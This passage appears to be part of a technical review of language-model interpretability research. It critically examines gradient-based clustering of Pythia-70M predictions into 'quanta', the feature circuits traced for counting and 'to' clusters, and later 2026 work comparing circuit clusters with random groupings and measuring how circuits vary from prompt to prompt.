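If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should follow a power law with a slope of about −1.08, which the theory predicts from Pythia's scaling curve. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, using the envelope of curves from runs with different numbers of clusters. The difference of 0.16 is within their estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2. They call the result encouraging and "very roughly" compatible with the theory, but also "quite imprecise". In *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud described it as "very tentative".

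An uncertainty of 0.2 is large for this purpose. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 corresponds to an α between 0.04 and 0.44. Doubling the size of a network would reduce its excess loss by about 3% at the lower end and about 26% at the upper end. That range includes both the exponent measured for Pythia and the exponent for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, which is about four times as large. The test would almost certainly have passed for any plausible scaling exponent.

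The sample is also too small for the ranks they measured. By the theory's own formula, 10,000 random samples would contain about 5 uses of the 100th most common quantum and fewer than one of the 1,000th. (These figures and the ones that follow are inferences, not results from the paper.)

Even a perfect method would not produce the predicted slope under these conditions. By the same formula, the 10,000 samples would involve roughly 6,000 distinct quanta, about 5,500 of them only once. Perfect sorting would put about 6 samples in the hundredth-largest group. Group sizes would fall to one by about rank 460 and stay there, so more than half of the range from rank 100 to 1,000 would be flat. A smooth slope of −1.24 across the whole range must come partly from how the algorithm divides samples that have no natural group.

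The run with 400 clusters has a similar problem. The 400 most common quanta would account for only about 42% of random samples, and the algorithm would have to put the other 58% into clusters where they didn't belong. We should therefore expect a fair number of junk clusters whether or not the theory is right.

The filters change these frequencies, but the paper doesn't measure by how much. Keeping only confident predictions should help, because it removes samples that need skills the model hasn't learned. If the model had learned only the 1,000 most common quanta, and every sample came from one of those, the 100th would have about 12 samples, but the 1,000th would still have only about one. The copying filter probably shrinks the largest groups, because it removes repeated phrases.

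At such small sizes, the measured and predicted slopes give cluster sizes that differ by only about one sample. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, cluster size falls by a factor of about 17 with a slope of −1.24 and about 12 with a slope of −1.08. Michaud used 50 as a rough size for the hundredth cluster when he explained the plot to Trazzi. From that starting point, the thousandth cluster would have about 3 samples with the steeper slope and about 4 with the shallower one.

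The two tests on artificial data give opposite answers on whether the measurement can be corrected for the method's known bias. On the parity task, QDG's estimate of the slope was too shallow by 0.3. If it made the same error on text, the true slope would be about −1.54, and the gap between theory and measurement would grow from 0.16 to 0.46.

In the toy model with random vectors in place of gradients, the method usually made slopes look too steep:

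| True slope | Measured slope |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | −1.05 |
| −0.9 | −1.20 |
| −1.0 | −1.22 |
| −1.1 | −1.30 |
| −1.2 | −1.34 |
| −1.3 | −1.38 |
| −1.4 | −1.40 |
| −1.5 | −1.65 |

By this table, a measured slope of −1.24 suggests a true slope of about −1.03, which is close to the prediction. But the measured slope is not very sensitive to the true one, moving only from −1.20 to −1.40 as the true slope goes from −0.9 to −1.4.

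The two tests disagree even at the parity task's true slope of −1.4, where the toy model gave exactly the right value. The parity test used gradients from a real network, which is a reason to trust it more. But neither test closely reproduces a transformer trained on natural language, so even the direction of the correction is unknown.

More samples would help with most of this. By the theory's formula, a million random samples would contain about 540 uses of the 100th quantum and 45 of the 1,000th, enough to measure a slope over the same ranks. Plotting the same curve for samples grouped by predicted token would also be useful, since token frequencies alone could produce a similar slope.

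### Larger models

No one seems to have published a run of QDG on a language model larger than Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues clustered ten times as many samples a year later, but on a model of the same size. Some researchers have since applied related methods, including the decomposition of fine-tuning gradients in *Gradient Atoms*, to models with billions of parameters. Those methods find directions in the gradients of whole training examples and do not group predictions of single tokens.

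Michaud and colleagues released the code for their experiments, and Marks and colleagues released their code, data and sparse autoencoders. The project page for *Sparse Feature Circuits* also links to a public website where readers can browse thousands of clusters and the circuits Marks and colleagues found for them. Because the website includes clusters that the researchers did not pick out for a figure, it is a better basis for judging the clusters' quality than the ten shown in the 2023 paper.

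It is hard to guess what a larger model would show. Michaud said in *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability* that the skills he found were "not super sophisticated" because the model was so small. Under the quantization hypothesis, a larger model would have the same common skills plus rarer ones, so 10,000 random samples would again mostly turn up commas and line breaks. To avoid this, one could cluster only the tokens that the larger model predicts confidently and Pythia-70M does not. Those predictions are also less likely to follow from the last two or three tokens, so grouping them by nearby text would be a weaker alternative to grouping them by gradients.

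## Tracing feature circuits for the clusters

Reading a cluster's samples can show that they look alike, but not how the model predicts them. Marks and colleagues therefore clustered Pythia-70M's confident predictions on The Pile and traced a circuit of SAE features for each cluster. This gave them thousands of circuits for behaviours that nobody had chosen in advance. They annotated two circuits in full and found that each contained more than one mechanism, though its cluster had seemed to come from only one.

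### Choosing and grouping the predictions

The pipeline starts with filters much like those used in 2023. Marks and colleagues kept samples with a loss below 0.1 or 0.3 nats, depending on the experiment. At the looser limit, the model may give the correct token a probability as low as about 74%.

Their filter for copying drops a sample if the last token of the context and the answer have already appeared as a consecutive pair in that context. This is stricter than the filter Michaud and colleagues used, which required a match of three tokens. The new rule would have removed at least four of the five printed samples in the TinyStories noun cluster, such as the second "his wagon". It also removes every repeat of a common pair like "of the", so clusters of stock phrases should contain mostly first uses.

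However, some predictions that rely on induction still pass the filter. Suppose a document contains "Step 1", "Step 2" and "Step 3", and the model has to predict "4" after the next "Step". The pair "Step 4" is new, so the filter keeps the sample, but the model may still look up the number that followed the previous "Step" and add one.

For the clustering itself, they tried five kinds of input:

| Input | What each sample's vector contains | Samples | Algorithm |
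|---|---|---|---|
| Dense activations | Activations from the model's own layers | 8,192 | Spectral clustering |
| Sparse activations | The strengths of the SAE features | 8,192 | Spectral clustering |
| Dense indirect effects | The estimated effect of setting each activation to zero | 8,192 | Spectral clustering |
| Sparse indirect effects | The same estimate for each SAE feature | 8,192 | Spectral clustering |
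| Parameter gradients | The gradient that QDG uses, after random projection | 100,000 | k-means |

The dense activations come from the attention outputs, the MLP neurons and the residual stream, which is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Contexts differ in length, so the researchers tried two ways to get vectors of equal size. One was to keep only the last few positions before the answer, which preserves word order but misses anything the model computed at earlier positions. The other was to add up the values over all positions, which covers every position but loses the information about which position each value came from.

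These inputs capture quite different kinds of similarity. Activations reflect everything the model represents at that point, whether or not it matters for the next token. Two predictions in patent documents could have similar activations because both sets encode that the text is a patent. An indirect effect is an activation multiplied by its gradient, so the activation counts only if changing it would affect the answer.

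Indirect effects also avoid two problems with parameter gradients. Take a layer y = Wx again. The simplest estimate of what happens to the loss m when an input x_i is set to zero is

−x_i ∂m/∂x_i = −Σ_j W_ji ∂m/∂W_ji

The right-hand side contains the parameter gradients, each multiplied by its parameter, so a weight of zero adds nothing to the vector, even if its gradient is large.

The second problem is that samples that use the same component can have opposite gradients for it. Take a component that determines whether the model writes "is" or "are", and suppose its activation is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. The gradient of the loss with respect to that activation might be −0.5 for plural subjects and +0.5 for singular ones. The product of activation and gradient is −0.5 in both cases, so the estimated effect of zeroing the activation is also the same, a rise in the loss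 of 0.5.

For these reasons, indirect effects look like the better trace of a mechanism. But Marks and colleagues don't report which input gave the best clusters, and simply comparing their runs couldn't settle the question, because the gradient run also used a different algorithm and twelve times as many samples.

For the spectral runs, they chose the number of clusters, k, that produced the most clusters with more than one context. The best k lies between 1, which gives one such cluster, and 8,192, which gives none because every sample is on its own. This rule penalizes clusters of one but otherwise favors splitting. A run that returned 4,096 pairs would score about ten times as high as one with 400 clusters of about 20 samples each, even if the larger clusters matched the model's mechanisms perfectly.

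### From a cluster to a circuit

In their work on subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues could compare a sentence about "the teacher" with one about "the teachers". Samples from ordinary text have no such partner. For clusters, the researchers therefore ask what would happen if a node's activation were zero:

1. Run the model on each sample in the cluster and use the loss, m = −log P(answer), as the measure of performance.
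2. For every SAE feature and every error term, at every position, estimate the indirect effect, which is the loss with that node set to zero minus the original loss. A positive effect means that the node helps.
3. Add up each node's effects over all positions in the context, then average over the samples in the cluster.
4. Keep the nodes whose average effect, ignoring its sign, is above a node threshold.
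5. Estimate the effects of the connections between nodes in the same way and keep those above an edge threshold.

The nodes can be chosen from 622,592 features in Pythia-70M. These features come from 19 dictionaries, one for the embeddings and three for each of the model's six layers. By the researchers' averages, about 1,900 of them are active at any one token.

Step 2 uses the same ten-point average of gradients as the agreement experiments, a method called integrated gradients. For a feature of strength a, the estimate is

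effect ≈ −a × (the average of ∂m/∂a at strengths 0, 0.1a, 0.2a, …, 0.9a)

The averaging is especially useful for confident predictions. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and a feature of strength 2 raises the log odds of the correct one from −1 to 5. The loss is 0.007 nats with the feature and 1.31 without it, so the feature's true effect is about 1.31. The gradient at the feature's actual strength gives an estimate of only 0.04, because the model is so confident that a small change in the feature barely changes the loss. The ten-step average gives 1.53, which is much closer. It is somewhat too high because the ten points include zero, where the gradient is largest, and leave out the full strength.

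Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on 30 subject-verb inputs and found good agreement. They don't report this check for the clusters, where the predictions are much more confident and the baseline is zero instead of a contrasting sentence.

(The 2024 preprint prints the formula as a sum, without dividing by ten, and the conference version divides. If the original code also left out the division, the thresholds given below are on a scale ten times too large.)

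Step 3 combines many small circuits into one. When the data follow a template, as with subject-verb agreement, the researchers keep separate nodes for the same feature at different positions. In a cluster of ordinary text, the fifth token of one sample doesn't correspond to the fifth token of another, so each feature has only one node.

Averaging the effects can hide whether a cluster has one mechanism or several. If half of the samples rely on feature A and the other half on feature B, with an effect of 1 nat each, each feature's average effect is 0.5 nats. The averages are the same if every sample relies on both features, with an effect of 0.5 nats each. In the first case, the cluster mixes two mechanisms and a better algorithm could separate them. In the second, each sample is polygenic, and assigning it to any single cluster would be wrong. The effects the pipeline computes for each sample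 before averaging would distinguish these cases, but the finished circuit doesn't include them.

The edges need one more piece of calculus. If u is an earlier node and d a later one that it feeds directly, the estimated effect of the edge is

(∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (0 − u)

With u = 2, ∂d/∂u = 0.5 and ∂m/∂d = −0.6, this gives 0.6 nats. An edge from one layer's residual stream to the next needs a correction to avoid double counting, because some of the influence passes through the attention and MLP parts in between, which have their own edges. If those routes account for 0.3 of the 0.5, the direct edge keeps 0.2, and its effect is 0.24 nats.

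### Cluster 382: counting upwards

The samples in cluster 382 continue a sequence. In one, a line of source code lists the numbers 1 to 7 and the model predicts 8. In another, installation instructions have reached the fourth "Step" and the model predicts 4. The cluster closely resembles the number cluster from 2023, and a reader would probably describe it as "the next number".

Marks and colleagues traced its circuit with a node threshold of 0.4 and an edge threshold of 0.04. Taken at face value, a node threshold of 0.4 nats includes a feature only if removing it would cut the probability of the correct token by about a third or more.

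The circuit begins with features for particular number tokens, such as "3". Later features respond to the same number in other forms as well, including "iii" and "Three". After that, two kinds of feature do most of the work:

- Succession features are general. They respond to sequences of chapter numbers, letters or Roman numerals and promote whatever comes next. The circuit has these in the attention part of layer 3 (counting from 0).
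- Narrow induction features each respond to one number. One of them recognises the pattern "A3 … A", where A can be any string, and promotes "3", "III" or "4". Another does the same for 7.

In the last layer, the outputs combine into features specific to one step of the count. The most active one turns 3 into 4 in lists where every item starts with the same string, such as "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2", "Chapter 3", "Chapter".

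The researchers conclude that the cluster is a union of distinct mechanisms. This is true in the sense that a feature for 3 is useless for predicting 8. But on the "Step" sample, the model seems to use induction and succession one after the other, finding the 3 and then moving on to 4, so they look more like two stages of a single procedure than alternative ways of continuing a list. Whether that procedure counts as one mechanism with interchangeable parts or as a separate mechanism for each number depends on how finely one divides it, which the circuit diagram doesn't determine.

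A prediction that needs both a general succession skill and some knowledge about the number 3 depends on at least two quanta, which is awkward for the quantization hypothesis however the algorithm groups the samples. Grouping them by the general skill leaves the number-specific skills without clusters of their own, while grouping them by number splits the general skill across several clusters. Cluster 382 includes both an 8 and a 4, so here the algorithm evidently grouped samples by the general skill, or perhaps just by the similarity between number tokens.

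The diagram probably also leaves out many narrow features. Suppose one tenth of the samples have 4 as the answer, and a feature helps only with those. To reach the threshold of 0.4 on average, it would have to lower the loss on each of them by 4 nats, raising the probability of the correct answer about 55-fold. Features for common numbers could pass if the cluster contains enough samples with those numbers, but a feature for a number that occurs in one or two samples would almost certainly fail, even if the model relied on it completely there.

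### Cluster 475: two routes to "to"

In cluster 475, the answer is always "to", followed by a verb. In the three samples that Marks and colleagues print, the model predicts "to" after "whether the defendant should be allowed", after "Reader bloggers are asked", and after a sentence in which David Cameron says he would like Britain to do something.

With a node threshold of 0.25 and an edge threshold of 0.001, the circuit starts with features for particular verbs that often take an infinitive, such as "remember" and "require". It then divides into two routes:

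- One route detects words that an infinitive can follow immediately. These include present-tense verbs, participles and adjectives, as in "They were excited to".
- The other detects an object standing between the verb and the infinitive, as in "They asked us to".

Both routes promote "to" in layer 5, and according to Marks and colleagues they do so "without fully intersecting".

This is the stronger of the two examples. The routes run in parallel and apply to different sentences. "Allowed" and "asked" can take an infinitive directly, so the first two samples fit the first route. "Would like Britain" has an object before the infinitive, so the third sample fits the second route. A linguist might well have predicted this division, but the label "predicts 'to' before a verb" doesn't show it.

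The low edge threshold of 0.001 makes the separation between the two routes a bit more convincing, because the diagram includes even very weak connections. The routes share their first stage, so they could fairly be described as two mechanisms with a common beginning, but nodes excluded by the 0.25 node threshold could still connect them.

If the model has two separate mechanisms for predicting "to", ablating the object features should stop it from predicting "to" after "would like Britain" but not after "should be allowed". Ablating the other route should have the opposite effect. Marks and colleagues report no such test for either cluster, so the claim that there are two mechanisms rests on estimated effects and the researchers' interpretation of what each feature responds to.

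### What the two clusters imply for QDG

Cluster 475 shows that samples can look alike and have the same answer but depend on different parts of the model. Tracing the commas after dates in the 2023 clusters might also reveal two or three routes.

Marks and colleagues don't say, in the preprint or in the main text of the conference version, which of the five inputs produced either cluster. The clusters may have come from parameter gradients, from SAE activations, or from two different runs, so we can't conclude that the two circuits were a test that QDG failed.

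The missing detail would change what each example means. If cluster 475 came from gradients, it would illustrate well how a shared answer makes gradients similar, however the model reached it. If it came from indirect effects, the problem would be with an input that should have been better at separating the different ways of reaching that answer. If it came from activations, the example would have little bearing on QDG.

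The cluster numbers give a slight indication of cluster size, but not of the input. If clusters are numbered consecutively, a run with a cluster 475 had at least 475 clusters. A spectral run with 8,192 samples would then average at most about 17 samples per cluster, compared with about 210 in the gradient run. One odd prediction affects an average over 17 samples much more than an average over 210, so it would help to know which figure applies.

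The clusters and their circuits may also not be independent. If the algorithm groups samples with similar indirect effects on SAE features, and the circuit consists of the largest average effects on those features, the circuit will tend to look tidy because both steps use nearly the same numbers. Clusters made from parameter gradients would be a fairer test, since the circuit would add information that the clustering had not used directly.

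### How far the evaluation goes

Marks and colleagues call the evaluation of these clusters and circuits "an important open problem". They tested circuits quantitatively on subject-verb agreement, a task they chose themselves, using contrasting sentences from earlier research. They report no faithfulness scores for the thousands of circuits found automatically.

Even for subject-verb agreement, the circuits small enough for people to read are not very faithful. For sentences where a relative clause separates the subject and verb ("The girl that the teacher sees has"), the researchers chose a threshold that would leave a manageable number of nodes to label. The resulting circuits had 86 nodes for Pythia-70M and 223 for Gemma-2-2B, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. Larger circuits were much more faithful, but nobody labelled every node in them. The circuits for clusters 382 and 475 were also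 small enough to annotate, so they may well leave out most of the model's performance too.

They also tested completeness, by ablating the circuit itself and keeping the rest of the model. Ablating only a few feature nodes was enough to wipe out performance on agreement, whereas it took hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M. So the nodes with the largest effects really are necessary for that task. (The faithfulness scores leave the early layers out of the test, because features there tend to respond to specific words, and the test sentences used different words from the ones that produced the circuit.)

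The same faithfulness test would be hard to apply to a cluster like 475, where the answer in every sample is "to". If the researchers ablated with averages over the cluster, a fully ablated model would probably still predict "to", and the denominator of the score would be close to zero. They could use averages from ordinary text or zeros instead, but the scores would no longer be comparable with those for agreement.

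Better evidence for finding features by zero ablation comes from a task outside the clustering pipeline. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced data, the classifier's predictions matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62%. They traced the classifier's circuit with the same zero-ablation method, judged 55 of its 67 features irrelevant to profession, and ablated them. The predictions then matched profession 88% of the time and gender 54%, close to chance. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing.

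This is a good result because the method found features the classifier depended on, and the researchers' labels were good enough to act on. It doesn't carry over completely to the clusters, because gendered pronouns and nursing terms are easy to label and the researchers knew which distinction they were looking for.

Grammatical features are harder to interpret. The crowdworkers, who had a background in machine learning, found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons but still gave randomly chosen SAE features an average of only 53 out of 100. Marks and colleagues noticed that the raters often described a feature by its topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. The distinction between the two routes in cluster 475 is entirely grammatical, and nobody independent has checked its labels.

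The error terms are another limitation. The preprint's table implies that they account for 17% of the variance in one attention layer, slightly above the stated range of 1–15%. Variance is also a poor guide to how much the errors affect the model's loss. In that attention layer, replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raises the loss by only 0.01 nats. In the residual stream after layer 3, the dictionary misses 4% of the variance, but the same replacement raises the loss by 0.58 nats.

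Each error term is a single unlabelled node in the circuit. If two routes pass through the same error node, the diagram can't show whether they use the same mechanism there or separate mechanisms that the node combines.

### Later work on the pipeline

In August 2026, the project page by Marks and colleagues still linked to the cluster browser, feature-circuits.xyz. The circuits there have no labels, so checking whether clusters like 382 and 475 are typical requires interpreting the features one by one, which is slow even for a few dozen clusters.

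Later researchers have mostly applied the circuit method to tasks they chose themselves. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, adapted it to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They studied prompts that give a few examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and leave the last one for the model to complete. They found features that detect which task the examples demonstrate and others that carry it out, and disabling the detection features also disabled the ones that carry out the task.

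The original method needed changes to work on these prompts, and two of the changes are relevant to the clusters. One was to measure the loss on every example pair in the prompt except the first, which gave better results than measuring only the probability of the final answer. When Kharlapenko and colleagues used only that probability, features that were important for the task often appeared to have strongly negative effects at earlier pairs. They suggest that copying may have dominated the prediction of the last pair, or that gradients became too weak by the time they reached the earlier ones.

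The other change was to give each feature separate nodes for different kinds of token, such as the arrow between two words and the word after it, instead of adding up the feature's effects over the whole prompt.

The cluster pipeline uses only the final answer and adds up effects over all positions. The circuit for cluster 382 could suffer from the same distortion, because a numbered list is also a repetitive text in which every item resembles the one to be predicted. A succession feature that helps at the last "Step" but has a misleading negative effect at the earlier ones might have a total effect close to zero and drop out of the circuit. It is unknown whether this happened, but recomputing the circuit with separate nodes for the last item would be a simple check.

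The method also takes a lot of compute on larger models. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes significant problems scaling the original approach, which needs a dictionary for every attention, MLP and residual-stream output. Integrated gradients add computation that grows with both the number of steps and the depth of the network.

The dictionaries may not be needed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as SAE features do, and presents a circuit-tracing pipeline built on neurons alone. This result and the earlier finding that neuron circuits for agreement needed about 1,500 nodes could both be right. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single entry of an activation vector, including entries of the residual stream and the attention output, while Arora and colleagues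 restrict their claim to the MLP's own units.

A neuron-based pipeline for clustering would avoid the error terms that come with SAE dictionaries, and it could run on any model without training dictionaries first. One could trace the samples of cluster 475 again in neurons to check whether the two routes to "to" are still there. If they were, the separation would be much less likely to be a product of the particular dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained.

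## Comparing clusters with random groupings

Marks and colleagues left open how to evaluate their clusters, so it is unclear whether the circuits they traced are any tidier than circuits for random groups of predictions. Several studies from 2026 help with this question, although they use attributions or traced circuits instead of parameter gradients and so don't test QDG itself. They test the idea behind it, that one can find mechanisms by grouping predictions according to some trace of the model's internal computation. Attributions are arguably a better trace than parameter gradients, so a failure in these studies would be a bad sign for QDG, but a success might not carry over to it.

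### Why a faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms

The faithful circuit that Rai and colleagues found for a mixture of addition and box prompts was part of a larger experiment with four tasks:

- Addition, such as "10 + 50 =".
- Entity binding, which is the box task.
- Indirect object identification (IOI), where the model completes a sentence like "When Ana and Tom left the shop, Tom handed a coat to" with the name of the other person.
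- Sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names. This is a standard test of induction.

For each pair of tasks, they found one circuit from 600 prompts of the first task, one from 600 prompts of the second, and one from 600 prompts split evenly between the two. Each circuit kept the 5% of the model's connections with the largest attributions. They then measured its faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task. For addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the scores were:

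| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is mostly the two single-task circuits put together. About 28% of its connections appear in both of those circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

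This can happen because a faithfulness test detects missing parts but not unrelated ones. Suppose the model uses connections 1 to 3 for one kind of prompt and 4 to 6 for another. A circuit with all six passes the test on both kinds, even if the two halves are unrelated. The 5% limit still allows circuits large enough to combine unrelated parts, with about 1,600 connections in GPT-2 Small and roughly 50,000 in the Llama model.

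The mixture can be uneven. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit found only on sequence completion did worse on IOI than the fully ablated model, with a faithfulness of −0.47. When IOI prompts made up 30% of the data, the resulting circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as one found on IOI alone, and at 40% it was just as faithful. A circuit could therefore explain all the samples in a cluster well even if a third of them didn't belong there.

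The effect appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair with integrated gradients, the method behind the scores above, and in seven of nine with plain attribution patching, a cruder estimate. In one exception, the circuit from mixed addition and entity-binding prompts scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively captured just one of the tasks.

For example, a high faithfulness score for the cluster of "to" predictions would not have shown whether the model makes those predictions in one way or two. To find out, a researcher has to split the cluster and check whether a circuit found on one part works on the other.

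### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts first and then finding a separate circuit for each group. Their version, DCD-Cluster (DCD stands for data-driven circuit discovery), has five steps:

1. For each prompt, estimate how much every connection between the model's attention heads and MLPs contributes to its preference for the correct answer over a wrong one.
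2. Rank the connections by the size of their contribution, ignoring the sign. Mark the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total with a 1 and all the others with a 0.
3. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each prompt's list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers.
4. Group the prompts with k-means.
5. Find one circuit for each group with an ordinary circuit-finding method.

The second step treats a connection that helps on one prompt and hurts on another as something the two prompts have in common, whereas in QDG opposite gradients push two samples apart. The first step also makes the method harder to apply to ordinary text. It requires an altered copy of every prompt, such as an IOI sentence in which a random name replaces the second "Tom", and arbitrary text has no obvious altered copy.

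To judge the groups, one needs some idea of which prompts really depend on different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues got this from their transfer tests between variants of the same task. There were 32 variants in all. Some replaced names with labels like "Person X", some reversed the order in which the names appeared, and others asked about a different position in a list of eight boxes. The 136 pairs, which come from three models, divide by task as follows:

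| Task | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than the test's noise, typically about 0.06. Of the seven pairs where transfer failed in both directions, three compare names with letter labels, one pair from each model. Three others compare the last box in the list with an earlier one. The seventh compares IOI sentences about three people with sentences that have an extra clause.

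Some of these failures are small. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the eighth box scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, where the fourth box's own circuit scored 0.98. The gap was much larger when the fourth box's circuit was tested on questions about the eighth, 0.63 against 0.93. It's hard to say that a circuit that keeps 92% of the performance belongs to a different mechanism.

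The noise estimate may also be too low. It comes from resampling the test prompts, but the circuit itself also depends on the prompts used to find it. Circuits found from two separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the seven pairs, and would be 0.03 for two random circuits of this size. The circuits in each pair therefore have a great deal in common, and finding each circuit several times would show how much of the remaining difference is chance.

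### How the clusters compare with random groups

For comparison, Rai and colleagues randomly assigned the prompts to groups that matched the clusters in number and size. They then found a circuit for each random group in the usual way.

When the data mixed different tasks, every cluster that DCD-Cluster produced contained prompts from only one task, in all three models. GPT-2 Small was given three variants each of IOI and sequence completion, and the algorithm produced seven clusters, four with only IOI prompts and three with only sequence prompts. The circuits for the sequence clusters were highly faithful on sequence prompts and scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits showed the reverse. The random groups each contained both tasks, so their circuits worked on both and did not distinguish between them.

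This shows that attributions contain enough information to tell tasks apart, but random assignment is a weak baseline. A list of repeated names looks very different from a sentence about two people in a shop, so sorting the prompts by their words would probably have separated the tasks just as well. The same objection applies to most of the published QDG clusters.

Variants of a single task are harder to separate because their prompts look more alike. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, DCD-Cluster put the two variants in different clusters. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts were in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment.

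The circuits gave a weaker result. If a cluster has its own mechanism, its circuit should work on its own variant and fail on the other. The DCD-Cluster circuits showed this pattern clearly for four of the seven pairs and weakly for a fifth, while circuits from random groups showed it for two. The comparison is suggestive at best, because if both methods were equally likely to produce the pattern, a split at least as favorable to the clusters as four to two would still occur about 30% of the time (treating the two sets of results as independent).

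For the other 129 pairs, the cluster circuits were not consistently more structured than the random ones. Circuits for random groups also differ from one another, because each comes from a different and fairly small set of prompts, so some of the structure in a set of cluster circuits would appear however the data was divided.

A clean grouping doesn't show that the clusters use different mechanisms. On sequence completion in Llama, for example, the method put the prompts with the shortest repeating patterns in their own cluster, where 199 of the 200 prompts came from that variant. But the circuit for that variant scored 0.84 on the next longer pattern, the same as that pattern's own circuit, and the longer pattern's circuit also worked on the shortest. The clustering had separated the prompts by a difference in their attributions that didn't affect which circuit the model needed. A QDG cluster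 could be clean for a similarly unimportant reason.

When entity-binding prompts differed only in whether commas or periods separated the items, each of Qwen's clusters contained equal numbers of the two variants. This is some evidence that a visible difference in the text isn't enough for the method to separate prompts.

All of the results within tasks also depend on knowing the number of variants, which a researcher studying ordinary text wouldn't know. Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters to that number because their automatic rule produced far too many, typically ten for comparisons with two or three variants. They describe the results as showing what the grouping can recover when the number is right. The random groups had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but it is weak evidence about a run of QDG with 400 clusters and no known number of skills.

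### How much circuits vary from prompt to prompt

A cluster's circuit is an average over the cluster's samples, so it is useful only if those samples rely on some of the same parts of the model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how often this happens. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions. Each circuit consisted of the 10% of units with the largest attributions.

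They then collected the units that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits and measured what share of a typical prompt's circuit those units covered. The median was 89% when the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but 4% when they were individual MLP neurons.

Whole components recur so often within a task partly because the same ones recur across tasks. Ablating a task's own set of components reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set. For neurons, the difference was 29 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Components are therefore of little use for identifying the task, even though they are consistent within it. Neurons distinguish tasks better, but the set involved mostly changes from one prompt to the next.

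The experiments on mixed tasks used a different test, which may explain why circuits for different tasks barely transferred there, even though their nodes were whole components. Li and Subramani removed a circuit and kept the rest of the model, so removing a part that every task needs damages every task. Rai and colleagues kept a circuit and removed the rest, and the shared parts are not enough to do a task on their own. Both results could hold if the model has parts that all tasks share, plus smaller parts or particular connections that differ between tasks.

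In Gemma-2-2B, SAE features, the units in Marks and colleagues' circuits, were only slightly more consistent across prompts than neurons and about as specific to their task. Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that even if a cluster contained a single, well-defined task, its feature circuit would leave out most of each prompt's own circuit.

Different prompts may still share a mechanism. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is between 23,000 and 35,000, and many of those near the cutoff probably have attributions so small that their rank changes by chance. The 4% that recur still amount to about 1,000 neurons, and ablating them seriously harmed performance on most tasks. A small core that contributes much of the performance, plus a much larger set of neurons that varies between prompts, would fit these results. An averaged circuit could describe the core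 well.

More worryingly, the choice of attribution method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different rule for passing credit back through the layers. For the same task, the component circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of only 0.23, whereas circuits for two different tasks, both from the gradient method, had an overlap of 0.56. DCD-Cluster groups prompts using the gradient method's attributions, so it would be worth checking whether RelP gives the same groups.

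Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied the variation between prompts. Their tracing method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backward to explain why each attention head attended where it did. An attention head compares two positions in the text along particular directions in the activation vectors. ACC++ searches for the smallest set of earlier outputs, along those directions, whose removal would make the head stop attending. It then repeats the search for the earlier heads. This produces a circuit for one prompt, with links that record both the components and the directions the model used.

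Researchers traced circuits on IOI prompts with 15 different wordings and two name orders, in which the person receiving the object comes either first or second. They measured how much each pair of circuits had in common and clustered the circuits without using the labels. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, and wording made little visible difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed more groups, which were small and followed the wording.

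The Pythia result raises a problem for QDG, whose main experiment used a smaller model from the same family. To a human, every prompt tests the same skill, but a method that grouped these prompts by computation would probably split them into several clusters, one for each phrasing. Cluster counts and sizes would then reflect the variety of phrasing in the data as much as the number of skills.

Franco and colleagues could also describe what separated the two groups in GPT-2. In both groups, an attention head in layer 9 helps copy the right name to the output. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads add a signal to it that an automated labeller described as the second item in a parallel pair, and the layer-9 head responds to that signal. When the right name comes first, this can't work, and the head depends on more general cues about repeated structure. The head therefore does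 the same job with different inputs, which a list of components would not show.

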